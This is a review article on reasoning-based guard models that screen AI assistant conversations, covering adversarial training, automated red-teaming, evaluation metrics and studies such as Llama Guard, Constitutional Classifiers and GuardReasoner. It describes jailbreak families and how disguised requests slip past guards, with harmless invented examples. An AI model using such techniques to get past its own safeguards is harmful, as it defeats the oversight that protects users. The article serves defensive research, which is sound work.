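# Adversarial training and automated red-teaming of reasoning-based guard models

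## What guard models do and how they are measured

A guard model is a separate model that reads the messages between a person and an AI assistant and labels them safe or unsafe under a safety policy. Companies train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, but that training fails often enough that many add a guard as a second layer. When the guard labels a request or an answer unsafe, the operator can block it. A reasoning-based guard writes an analysis, called a rationale, as well as the label.

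People who want forbidden answers disguise their requests, and a guard that catches a plainly worded request may miss the same request inside a story or in another language. Developers harden the guard by training it to let fewer disguised harmful requests through. Much of this work is adversarial training, in which developers pick or generate training examples that the current guard gets wrong. To find enough of these examples, they use automated red-teaming, in which a model or a search program does the searching that human testers used to do.

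### Where a guard sits

The basic design comes from *Llama Guard*, in which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to check requests and answers as two separate tasks. The input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The output is "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by the codes of the categories violated.

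In their example, the guard checks a harmless question and then the assistant's reply. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The guard assesses the question under a policy with categories for violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning, and outputs "safe". The assistant then tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The guard is now instructed to assess the assistant's side of the conversation, and it outputs "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. A guard that checked only the user's question would have let this reply through.

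Guards in both positions assess text without steering how the assistant produces it. For this reason, *ReasoningGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence inside the assistant, treats them as a supplement to the assistant's own safety training. Checking the answer causes delay if the guard has to wait for the full text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, avoided this delay at the AI company Anthropic with an output guard that produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. A second guard checks the input.

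When one guard sees only the request and another sees only the answer, they can miss an answer in coded language, because it can look harmless without the request that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single guard that reads the answer together with the request. Because this guard needs more compute, a classifier that needs less screens the traffic first. In one version of the system, it passed only about 10% of traffic on to the guard.

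### Labels and rationales

A plain classifier outputs only a label or a score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier does not receive the policy as input. Developers label thousands of examples according to the policy and train the classifier to predict those labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the text as input and produce a rationale and a verdict, so an operator can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

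Among reasoning-based guards the order of the two outputs matters. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. A reason-first guard writes the rationale and then the verdict, the order that Liu, Gao and colleagues chose for *GuardReasoner* (2025). With x for the input, r for the rationale and y for the verdict, the probability of the whole output is

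P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

and the rationale sits among the things the verdict depends on. A verdict-first guard reverses the order:

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

If a guard gives its verdict before its explanation, the verdict depends on the input alone and the explanation cannot change it. The guard in *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives its label in a first round and a critique in a second, which the operator can skip. In Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the first token is the risk category, the probability of that token serves as a confidence score, and the guard writes an explanation only on demand.

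Training a verdict-first guard to write rationales can still improve its verdicts, because the training changes the same weights that produce the label. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned one base model with critiques and again without them. The average F1 score (a combined accuracy measure, defined below) on four benchmarks was 74.8 with critiques and 72.3 without. The version trained with critiques scored higher on two of the benchmarks and slightly lower on the other two.

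A rationale can affect the verdict in a reason-first guard, but the evidence so far suggests that it seldom does. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once to write a rationale before the verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively. When Na had a reasoning guard write new rationales for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar test in which 2.5% of verdicts on text changed. These low rates do not prove that the rationale has no effect, since two rationales for the same input may support the same verdict. But Na also found that the guard's internal state indicated the final verdict almost from the first words of the rationale, with about the same confidence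 as at the end.

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports a comparable experiment at NVIDIA on a larger model, with results somewhat more favourable to reasoning. On standard safety benchmarks, the reason-first guard scored barely higher than the label-only one, at 0.841 against 0.832. On custom policies not seen in training, it scored 0.878 against 0.845. This fits Na's expectation that a rationale should help when the rules are complicated and the decision takes several steps. Both sets of averages mix plain and disguised requests, so neither shows whether a rationale helps with disguised requests in particular.

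Reasoning can also lead a guard to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. The training scheme in *AdaGuard* (2026) gives a penalty of 1.25 when this happens and a reward of 1.5 when reasoning corrects a verdict that would have been wrong without it. Human reviewers should not assume that a fluent rationale truly describes how the guard reached its label, because, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), developers of reasoning-based guards have generally not tested whether it does.

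### Disguised requests and the people who send them

A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a harmful answer past an AI system's safeguards. Most jailbreaks contain a disguised request, which asks for the same thing as the original in different wording, language or framing. The tiger question would become a (harmless) disguised request if someone translated it into French or gave it to a character in a film script. Sharma and colleagues worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable prompt or strategy that works on the great majority of harmful requests in a domain. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs many reliable answers, so a jailbreak that worked only once would not help much.

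Jailbreaks that share one kind of disguise form an attack family. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on assistants. The families that fit in one prompt include persuasion, nested fictional scenes and adopted personas. Other families spread the request over several turns or exploit the assistant's step-by-step reasoning. Some families specifically target guards. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that scatters fragments of a request through innocent text and another that gets the assistant to answer in a disguised form.

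Attack families matter because a guard may learn to detect the disguise instead of the harmful request. If every role-play prompt in the training data is harmful, a guard can do well in training by labelling all role-play unsafe. After training, it would then wrongly flag harmless role-play, such as a novelist's, and the rule would not help it detect attacks from a new family.

An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt to the defence it faces, for instance by rewording a request until the guard lets it through. A fixed list of old jailbreaks doesn't adapt in this way, so a guard can score well against the list and still fail against an attacker who spends a few hours trying variations.

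### Three ways to train a guard

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a guard model. Developers show the model inputs with the desired outputs and adjust its weights to make those outputs more probable. The desired output is a label for a plain classifier, while a reasoning-based guard also learns to produce a rationale, usually from examples written by a larger model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit how far the weights drift. Liu and colleagues drew both outputs from their own guard, one with a correct verdict and one with a wrong one.

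Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The guard produces several answers to the same input, and a rule scores each one, most simply by whether its verdict matches the known label. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. This method requires correct labels but no written example answers.

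### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard reads 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, with these invented results:

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful inputs | 90 | 10 |
| 100 harmless inputs | 5 | 95 |

*Unsafe recall* is the share of harmful inputs that a guard labels unsafe, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. A guard that labels 90 of 100 harmful inputs and 5 of 100 harmless inputs unsafe has an unsafe recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

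*F1* is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of unsafe labels that are correct. Here the guard gave 95 unsafe labels and 90 were correct, so precision is 94.7% and F1 is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 5 + 10), or 92.3%.

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets through within a stated number of attempts. If the 100 harmful inputs are treated as 100 different goals with one attempt each, and a goal counts as reached when the guard labels the input safe, the rate is 10%. If the attacker then rewords the 90 that failed and 9 of them pass, the rate within two attempts is 19%. The guard has not changed, so an attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts.

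Measuring a guard also requires a rule for what counts as "getting through". A jailbreak can pass the guard and still fail if the assistant refuses or gives a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer.

Papers on guards mostly report F1, which hides whether a guard tends to miss violations or flag allowed content. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports tests of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on two sets of custom rules. On rules for an online shop, the model had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.99 (F1 0.77), so it missed about a third of the violations. On rules that widened or narrowed existing categories, it had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.52 (F1 0.67), so nearly half of what it flagged was allowed. These results come from a competitor's tests on its own benchmarks.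 Precision and F1 also shift with the proportion of harmful inputs in the test, and in real traffic that proportion is far below half.

Most guards give each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones, so recall is only informative alongside the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Na compared a small label-only classifier with a reasoning guard, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. The classifier caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, even though Na's F1 scores for the two kinds of guard were within two points of each other. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's scores clustering near 0 and 1, so that they barely distinguish one doubtful case from another.

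### Two questions for the evidence

The first question about any hardened guard is whether its gains carry over to new attacks. Researchers approximate these with held-out attacks, which they use only for testing, not training. Anthropic's system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with the guards of Sharma and colleagues, compared with 14% without them. Those guards output scores without rationales, so the result may not hold for reasoning-based guards. The protection also did not fully last. Cunningham and colleagues retested guards of that generation and found that attacks from the fragment and coded-answer families got past them.

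The second question is how much hardening increases over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Over-refusal most affects people whose questions resemble dangerous ones, such as chemistry students and crime writers. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the share of traffic flagged to 0.05%. Both figures cover all traffic, most of which looks nothing like an attack, so neither gives the false-positive rate for these students and writers.

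## The adversarial training objective and its first uses on text classifiers

Adversarial training tries to lower a guard's error on the worst version of each request that an attacker could write, whereas ordinary training lowers its average error on the requests that developers have collected. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and then applied it to text classifiers, neither of which write rationales, years before reasoning-based guards appeared.

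### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With x′ for a changed version of an input x, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

- θ stands for the weights of the guard.
- x is a request and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless.
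- E is the average over all pairs of requests and labels that the guard might meet.
- S(x) is the set of changed versions that the attacker may use. For a guard, these are the disguises of x.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the guard's output moves away from the correct label.

The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches S(x) for the disguise with the highest loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to lower the loss on that disguise.

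A common choice for L is −ln p, where p is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. Suppose a guard reads three versions of one harmful request, with these invented results:

| Version | Probability of "harmful" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Inside a film script | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Translated into French | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Training on the plain version would change very little, because the guard already gets it right. The inner step picks the French version, and the outer step adjusts the weights to raise its p from 0.10. The gradient of this loss with respect to the guard's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 45 times as large for the French version (0.90) as for the plain one (0.02). If the update raises p for the French version to 0.80, its loss drops to 0.22 and the film script becomes the disguise with the highest loss. Developers therefore repeat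 the search after each update.

The same objective covers harmless requests, for which the worst disguise is the one the guard scores as most harmful. *DARWIN* (2026) applies the objective to a guard model for both harmful and harmless requests, but caps the number of disguise attempts instead of running a full search.

If the loss is small for every x′ in S(x), no permitted disguise can fool the guard. This guarantee covers only inputs in S(x), and it holds only if the search found the true worst case. Both conditions seem manageable for images. Mądry and colleagues let S(x) contain every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small fixed amount. Their search measures how the loss responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats within the limit. The search ended at similar losses from 100,000 random starting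 points around a picture, which suggests but does not prove that no much worse picture lay nearby. Even so, against the strongest attacks in the study, the trained networks classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of small photographs.

### What changes when the input is text

Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) therefore changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. The changed embeddings usually match no actual word, so they do not correspond to anything a user could type.

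An attacker who has to send real text must try different wordings. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared people with programs at this task. People who swapped words while watching the classifier's response changed its label in about half of cases and needed 10.9 tries on average, while some of the programs needed thousands. Repeating such a search for every training example after every update soon takes a lot of computation, so in practice developers train on strong adversarial wordings without searching for the strongest ones.

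The set S(x) is also hard to define. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an "indistinguishable" change has no clear counterpart in text, because two different sentences never look the same. Someone attacking a guard doesn't need to hide the edits anyway, and can write a whole story around the request. Developers therefore have to decide which disguises to include in S(x), and training a guard against synonym swaps doesn't guarantee that it will resist role-play. Whether hardening helps against new attacks depends on how the guard handles inputs outside S(x).

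The most awkward difficulty is that rewriting a text may change its correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a negative review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The classifier then correctly labelled the review positive.

Attacks on text classifiers often change the meaning of the text. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two synonym-swapping attacks had preserved the meaning of reviews, with 4 meaning "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened the rules of one attack until raters roughly agreed that it preserved meaning, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and found that around 90% of the machine-made examples either changed the meaning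 or misled human annotators too.

This is worse for adversarial training than ordinary label noise, because the inner step selects for mislabeled examples. Suppose a program rewrites a request for help with stealing a tiger, and one version asks how a zoo can *prevent* the theft. The guard correctly gives this version a probability of 0.03 of being harmful. If the program keeps the original "harmful" label, the loss is 3.51, higher than for any genuine disguise in the table above, and the guard learns to flag a harmless question. Automated attackers therefore need a reward for preserving the request's intent as well as for fooling the guard.

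Early results from training on machine-made examples were mixed. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), training raised one news classifier's accuracy under attack from 16.5% to 32.7%, still well below its 94.5% accuracy on unaltered text. Morris and colleagues trained one film-review classifier on examples from the original attack and another on examples from the stricter one, and neither became significantly more robust.

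### Offensive messages

One way to keep the labels correct is to have people write the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (2019) trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, using about 115,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. They then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, with two tries for each of five points. A message counted as offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the sender had just met online. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far, and workers then had to fool both the new version and the original.

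The average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The workers' messages also contained less swearing and more negation and figurative language than ordinary offensive messages.

As a control, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. The table gives F1 scores for the original classifier and for versions trained on each kind of extra data.

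| Test messages | Original | With ordinary extra data | With adversarial extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Messages written to beat a classifier | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero by construction, since workers could submit only messages it had missed. The gap between 41.8 and 67.6 shows that the classifier learned something from the adversarial messages that it did not learn from the same number of ordinary ones.

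Training on first-round messages helped only a little against later attacks. The classifier trained only on those messages caught 22 of the 100 third-round test messages, compared with 7 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary messages. Even the final classifier, which had trained on other third-round messages, caught only 50 of the 100.

In a further round, workers instead saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply to it, and their average score against the final classifier rose again to 2.89. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but cruel after a question about self-harm. The classifier had learned from single messages, so part of this failure occurred because it lacked the context. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these replies, one that also read the preceding conversation reached an F1 of 66.4, compared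 with 59.0 for one that read the reply alone.

The hardening also lowered precision on the Wikipedia comments from 85.3% to 71.4%, while recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. These figures imply that the final classifier wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as the original. A classifier trained on ordinary extra data instead wrongly flagged only about a quarter more than the original. A likely reason is that every message written to beat the classifier was offensive, while the harmless examples came from everyday small talk.

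### Injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a more ambitious goal in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted methods for settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that continues short story excerpts and a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt.

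The classifier was small, at 304 million parameters, and started from about 166,000 labelled story snippets. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but received a low injury score.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still received a low score.
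- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements by how far each would lower the score.

The tool is a hybrid version of the inner step, in which a program suggests edits that raise the loss and a person judges whether the injury is still there. Other people labelled each result before it entered the training data. They found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training snippets and 21% of the paraphrases, so labelling every snippet "injury" by default would have made most of those labels wrong.

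After all three rounds, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13 minutes against the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Both ways of attacking had also supplied training examples, so the doubled times mostly show robustness to kinds of attack the classifier had trained on. Classifiers trained only on the handwritten snippets and paraphrases also took longer to beat with the tool, so some robustness carried over to tool-assisted attacks.

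The training made no measurable difference on ordinary story text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the false-positive rate went from 25.5% to 24.5%. Ziegler and colleagues could accept this rate because a story generator can produce another sentence, but a guard that blocked a quarter of harmless requests would be useless in most products.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had made failures harder to find without eliminating them. Many of the contractors' later examples were borderline, such as an injury that the text only implied. But when the researchers used the tool themselves and tried different tactics, they still found snippets with direct injuries that the classifier let through. They took this as a sign that adversarial training needs stronger and more varied attackers. They also doubted whether such strict thresholds would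 work for less restricted writing tasks, and expected a larger classifier to do better. By their measurements, the training adds less than half an hour of work for an attacker who needs only one success.

Their attempt to replace the contractors with a language model failed. They had no automatic way to check whether a snippet contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for text on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had flagged a harmless snippet, and the model's output also lacked variety. Ziegler and colleagues also saw a deeper obstacle. If a language model could recognise injuries better than their best classifier, they could turn that model into a better classifier. The problem is somewhat easier for guard models, because an attacker can start from a request that people have already judged harmful and then only has to check that the disguised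 version keeps the same intent.

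## Teaching guards to explain what a disguised request asks for

Developers can also use requests that people have already labelled to teach a guard to reason. They show a stronger model a request and its label, have it write an analysis that leads from one to the other, and fine-tune the guard to produce both the analysis and the label. They hope the guard will learn to work out what a disguised request asks for instead of reacting to the disguise. Guards trained this way catch many disguised requests, but some guards that output only labels do about as well, so it is unclear how much the written analysis helps.

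### Making the rationales

Liu and colleagues built the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons before it labels, from four public collections of requests and answers that had labels but no explanations. The largest collection, which supplied 68% of the final examples, was the training set for WildGuard, a guard that outputs only labels. The labels cover up to three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the assistant refused.

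For each example, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the request, the answer and the correct labels. They asked it to think step by step, keep each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion, and follow a fixed format. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, or about 3.6 per example. They then fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to write the analysis before the labels.

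With x for the input, r for the rationale and y for the correct label, the loss on one example is

L = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The first term falls as the guard gets better at reproducing the teacher's analysis, and the second falls as it gets better at giving the right label after that analysis. GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per input, compared with 17 for a version that outputs only labels, so most of the tokens it learns to imitate are analysis. The second term is easy to reduce because GPT-4o had the label when it wrote the analysis, which therefore almost always points to that label. The difficult decision is whether to start arguing for "harmful" or "harmless", and it is part of the first term, along with hundreds of tokens of routine wording. This may be why Na could read the final label from a guard's internal state almost from the first words of the analysis.

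A teacher can also write a poor analysis or defend a wrong label. Liu and colleagues relied on instructing the teacher to keep its reasoning and conclusion consistent. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a filter. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3, proposed its own label with each analysis, and they kept the label if at least one of two existing guards agreed. For most of the remaining cases, they supplied the correct label and had the teacher rewrite the analysis. They estimated that about 3% of the original labels in their sources were wrong. The filter checks only labels, so a weak analysis with the right label still enters the training data.

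Shen and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, which cut the number of requests from about 482,000 to 163,000. They compared harmful requests only with other harmful ones, and harmless requests only with other harmless ones. Pooling the two might have deleted a harmless request because it resembled a harmful one, and a guard needs such pairs to learn the difference.

### GuardReasoner on disguised requests

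Four of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used for harmful requests and answers include disguised requests. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard and for the largest GuardReasoner after further training on hard examples.

| Test | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, requests | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| WildGuardTest, requests | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| HarmBench, answers | 86.3 | 85.5 |
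| WildGuardTest, answers | 75.4 | 78.2 |

GuardReasoner, unlike WildGuard, was trained on examples from the training set of ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This may explain some of its large gain on ToxicChat, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their guard is more robust to attacks. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points on the requests in WildGuardTest, where both guards had trained on data from the same collection. No attack family was held out of training for these tests, so they provide little evidence about new attacks.

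GuardReasoner's average F1 across the three tasks was 84.1, compared with 78.6 for its teacher, GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step. GuardReasoner can outscore its teacher because GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote the training rationales, but not when it was tested. GPT-4o also rejected over a third of the test inputs, apparently because they contained harmful content, and the researchers counted each rejection as a "harmful" or "refusal" label.

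### Restating the intent

An intent rationale restates what a request asks for before the guard judges it. A general analysis may cover the topic, tone and policy without separating the request from its disguise. The invented examples below show how a teacher might write intent rationales for two disguised requests, one harmful and one harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Write a film scene in which a retired keeper teaches his nephew to get the tiger out of our city zoo. The plan has to work in real life." | "Write a film scene in which two thieves argue about who forgot to buy meat for the tiger they stole." |
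| What the teacher receives | The request, its plain version ("How do I steal a tiger from the zoo?") and the label "unsafe" | The request and the label "safe" |
| Rationale | "The scene is only a frame. The user wants a plan that works at a real zoo, so the main intent is to steal a tiger." | "The theft is over when the scene begins. Nothing in the argument would help anyone take an animal, so the main intent is to get a funny scene." |

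Both requests use a film scene and mention a stolen tiger, so a guard cannot label both correctly by reacting to either feature. For this reason, *DARWIN* also trains its guard on disguised harmless requests.

Shen and colleagues trained a guard that writes down a possible good intention, a possible harmful intention, and what a safer version of the request should keep. It then picks one of four labels, from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful". It rejects requests with the last label and can rewrite the others before they reach the assistant. After supervised training, the researchers improved the guard with GRPO.

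They tested their guard on 50 harmful requests, disguised by five attack methods and sent to four assistants. Without a guard, the average attack success rate ranged from 40% to 74%, depending on the assistant. The largest version of their guard, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to at most 0.8%. WildGuard reduced it to between 4.8% and 6.4%, and GuardReasoner to between 7.2% and 10.4%.

One attack method, ReNeLLM, accounted for nearly all of the difference between WildGuard and GuardReasoner. It rewords a request and nests it inside another task. It succeeded on 34% to 48% of requests with GuardReasoner in place and on 20% to 26% with WildGuard. With only 50 requests the margin is uncertain (22 successes against 11 for one assistant), but GuardReasoner did worse with all four assistants. It had trained on WildGuard's data with rationales added, while WildGuard had learned from labels.

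Shen and colleagues' near-perfect result for their own guard should be discounted somewhat. They took the attack prompts from runs against an unguarded assistant or from earlier publications, so no attacker adapted to any of the guards. Unlike the other guards, theirs could also rewrite a request to make it harmless. The middle-sized version of their guard, trained on the same data, let through 24% to 34% of the ReNeLLM attacks, more than the smallest version did.

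The comparison with other guards is even less rigorous on ordinary benchmarks. The largest version of the new guard reached an average F1 of 99.4, compared with 77.9 for GuardReasoner. But the evaluation counted the new guard as over-refusing only when it gave a harmless request the most severe label, while any "unsafe" label on a harmless request counted against the other guards. Four of the six benchmarks also share sources with the training data.

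Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, applied intent rationales to assistants instead of guards. Their method, Intent-FT, fine-tunes an assistant to state the intent of every request before answering it. The main training set contains 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 ordinary harmless ones. For each harmful request, a teacher model sees the plain and disguised versions and explains how they are related. For each harmless request, which has no plain version, the teacher writes a short restatement. The researchers kept verdicts out of the intents because an assistant that wrongly called a request harmful would then refuse it.

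They attacked the trained assistants with methods that were not used to create the training disguises. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request after reading each response. Adaptive Attack combines a fixed template with an ending that a search program keeps adjusting. DeepInception is a single template of nested fictional scenes. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on 100 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score. "Prompted" assistants were told to analyse the intent but received no extra training.

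| Assistant | Defence | PAIR | Adaptive Attack | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 88 | 90 | 49 |
| | Prompted | 32 | 17 | 0 |
| | Intent-FT | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 99 | 99 | 63 |
| | Prompted | 89 | 92 | 0 |
| | Intent-FT | 22 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 98 | 63 | 86 |
| | Prompted | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| | Intent-FT | 40 | 0 | 0 |

This is better evidence about new attacks than the guard benchmarks provide, because PAIR and Adaptive Attack adjusted their attempts to the defended assistant. The protection is still partial, since PAIR achieved between a fifth and two fifths of its goals in only three rounds of 15 parallel attempts. On 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam, the trained versions of Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused less often than the originals.

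### Whether the written reasoning causes the gain

A guard trained on rationales usually differs from its competitors in other ways, such as its base model and training data. To isolate the effect of the rationales, researchers have to train the same model on the same examples with and without them. Liu and colleagues made this comparison with their four collections. The table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before further training on hard examples.

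| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four collections | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Rationales and labels, all four collections | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |

The gain from 67.5 to 83.3 is not decisive evidence for rationales, because the label-only baseline is suspiciously weak. Adding three collections to WildGuard's data lowered the baseline's score at recognising refusals by 31 points. The baseline also scored 12 points lower at detecting harmful requests than the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model given the same training. Something other than the lack of rationales probably went wrong. At detecting harmful answers, where the baseline did not collapse, rationales added only 0.3 points.

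The published WildGuard model is a stronger baseline. Trained on labels alone and with less data, it averaged 82.0 on the same three tasks, only 1.3 points below the guard trained with rationales, though it started from a different base model.

The comparisons with sound baselines found small effects. Na found no gain from writing a rationale first, while Sreedhar and colleagues found gains of about one point on standard benchmarks and three on unfamiliar policies. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report scores for two guards trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset. On that dataset's own test, the guard that writes its reasoning scored 85.7 and the one that doesn't scored 86.8. On WildGuard's test, the first guard scored higher, at 83.4 to 82.1. The guards may differ in other ways too,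 but the pattern fits what Sreedhar and colleagues found.

Training on data that matches the test can matter more than reasoning. In the same list, a classifier trained on ToxicChat without rationales scored 82.2 on ToxicChat, compared with 74.8 for the largest GuardReasoner.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether a guard needs to write out its reasoning to make a decision. Their earlier reasoning guard, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, writes the strongest harmless reading of each request, the strongest harmful reading, and a comparison of the two. Its successor, LR-GUARD, replaces this text with 32 slots placed after the request: eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison. Each slot starts as a learned list of numbers, and the network processes all 32 in a single pass before it gives a verdict.

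The older guard acts as the teacher. For each of the three parts, training compares a summary h of the teacher's internal state with a summary z of the corresponding slots and minimises

1 − cos(h, z)

which is zero when the two summaries point in the same direction. Training also pushes the verdict towards the correct label and teaches a separate component to reconstruct the teacher's text from the slots on demand. When the teacher gets a label wrong, training ignores its comparison and verdict and gives its two readings a quarter of their usual weight.

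The researchers trained a version of LR-GUARD on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. LR-GUARD had a higher F1 score than its teacher in six of the nine combinations, including two of the three where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Every gap was smaller than 1.5 points, and repeated training runs varied by up to about one point, so the two guards are roughly equal. On a separate collection of disguised requests, LR-GUARD missed 3.3% of the harmful ones and its teacher 3.85%. Processing one request at a time, LR-GUARD took about half a second per verdict and its teacher took nearly ten seconds.

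The slots affect the verdict. When Islam and colleagues replaced the slots' contents with those from an input with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. A guard can therefore reach verdicts of the same quality without writing anything first. This doesn't show that a guard can be trained without rationales, because LR-GUARD learned from the teacher's text and from the teacher's internal states while writing it. Wen and colleagues found a gain from critiques, which suggests that rationales can help in training.

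The best evidence that the text itself can matter comes from assistants. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had already broken the original assistants and added to each one the intent that an Intent-FT assistant had written for it. The original assistants had no new training, so any change had to come from the added text. The text stopped nearly all of the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many of those on Llama, but helped Qwen much less. Part of the effect may not depend on the content of the intents, since any extra text could disrupt a prompt that an attacker had tuned without it.

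Writing out a request's intent may also help assistants more than guards. Safety training often teaches an assistant little more than to open with a refusal, and some attacks work by forcing a compliant opening. If the assistant must first state the intent, it decides whether to help after those opening words. A guard only has to output a label, so this weakness does not affect it in the same way.

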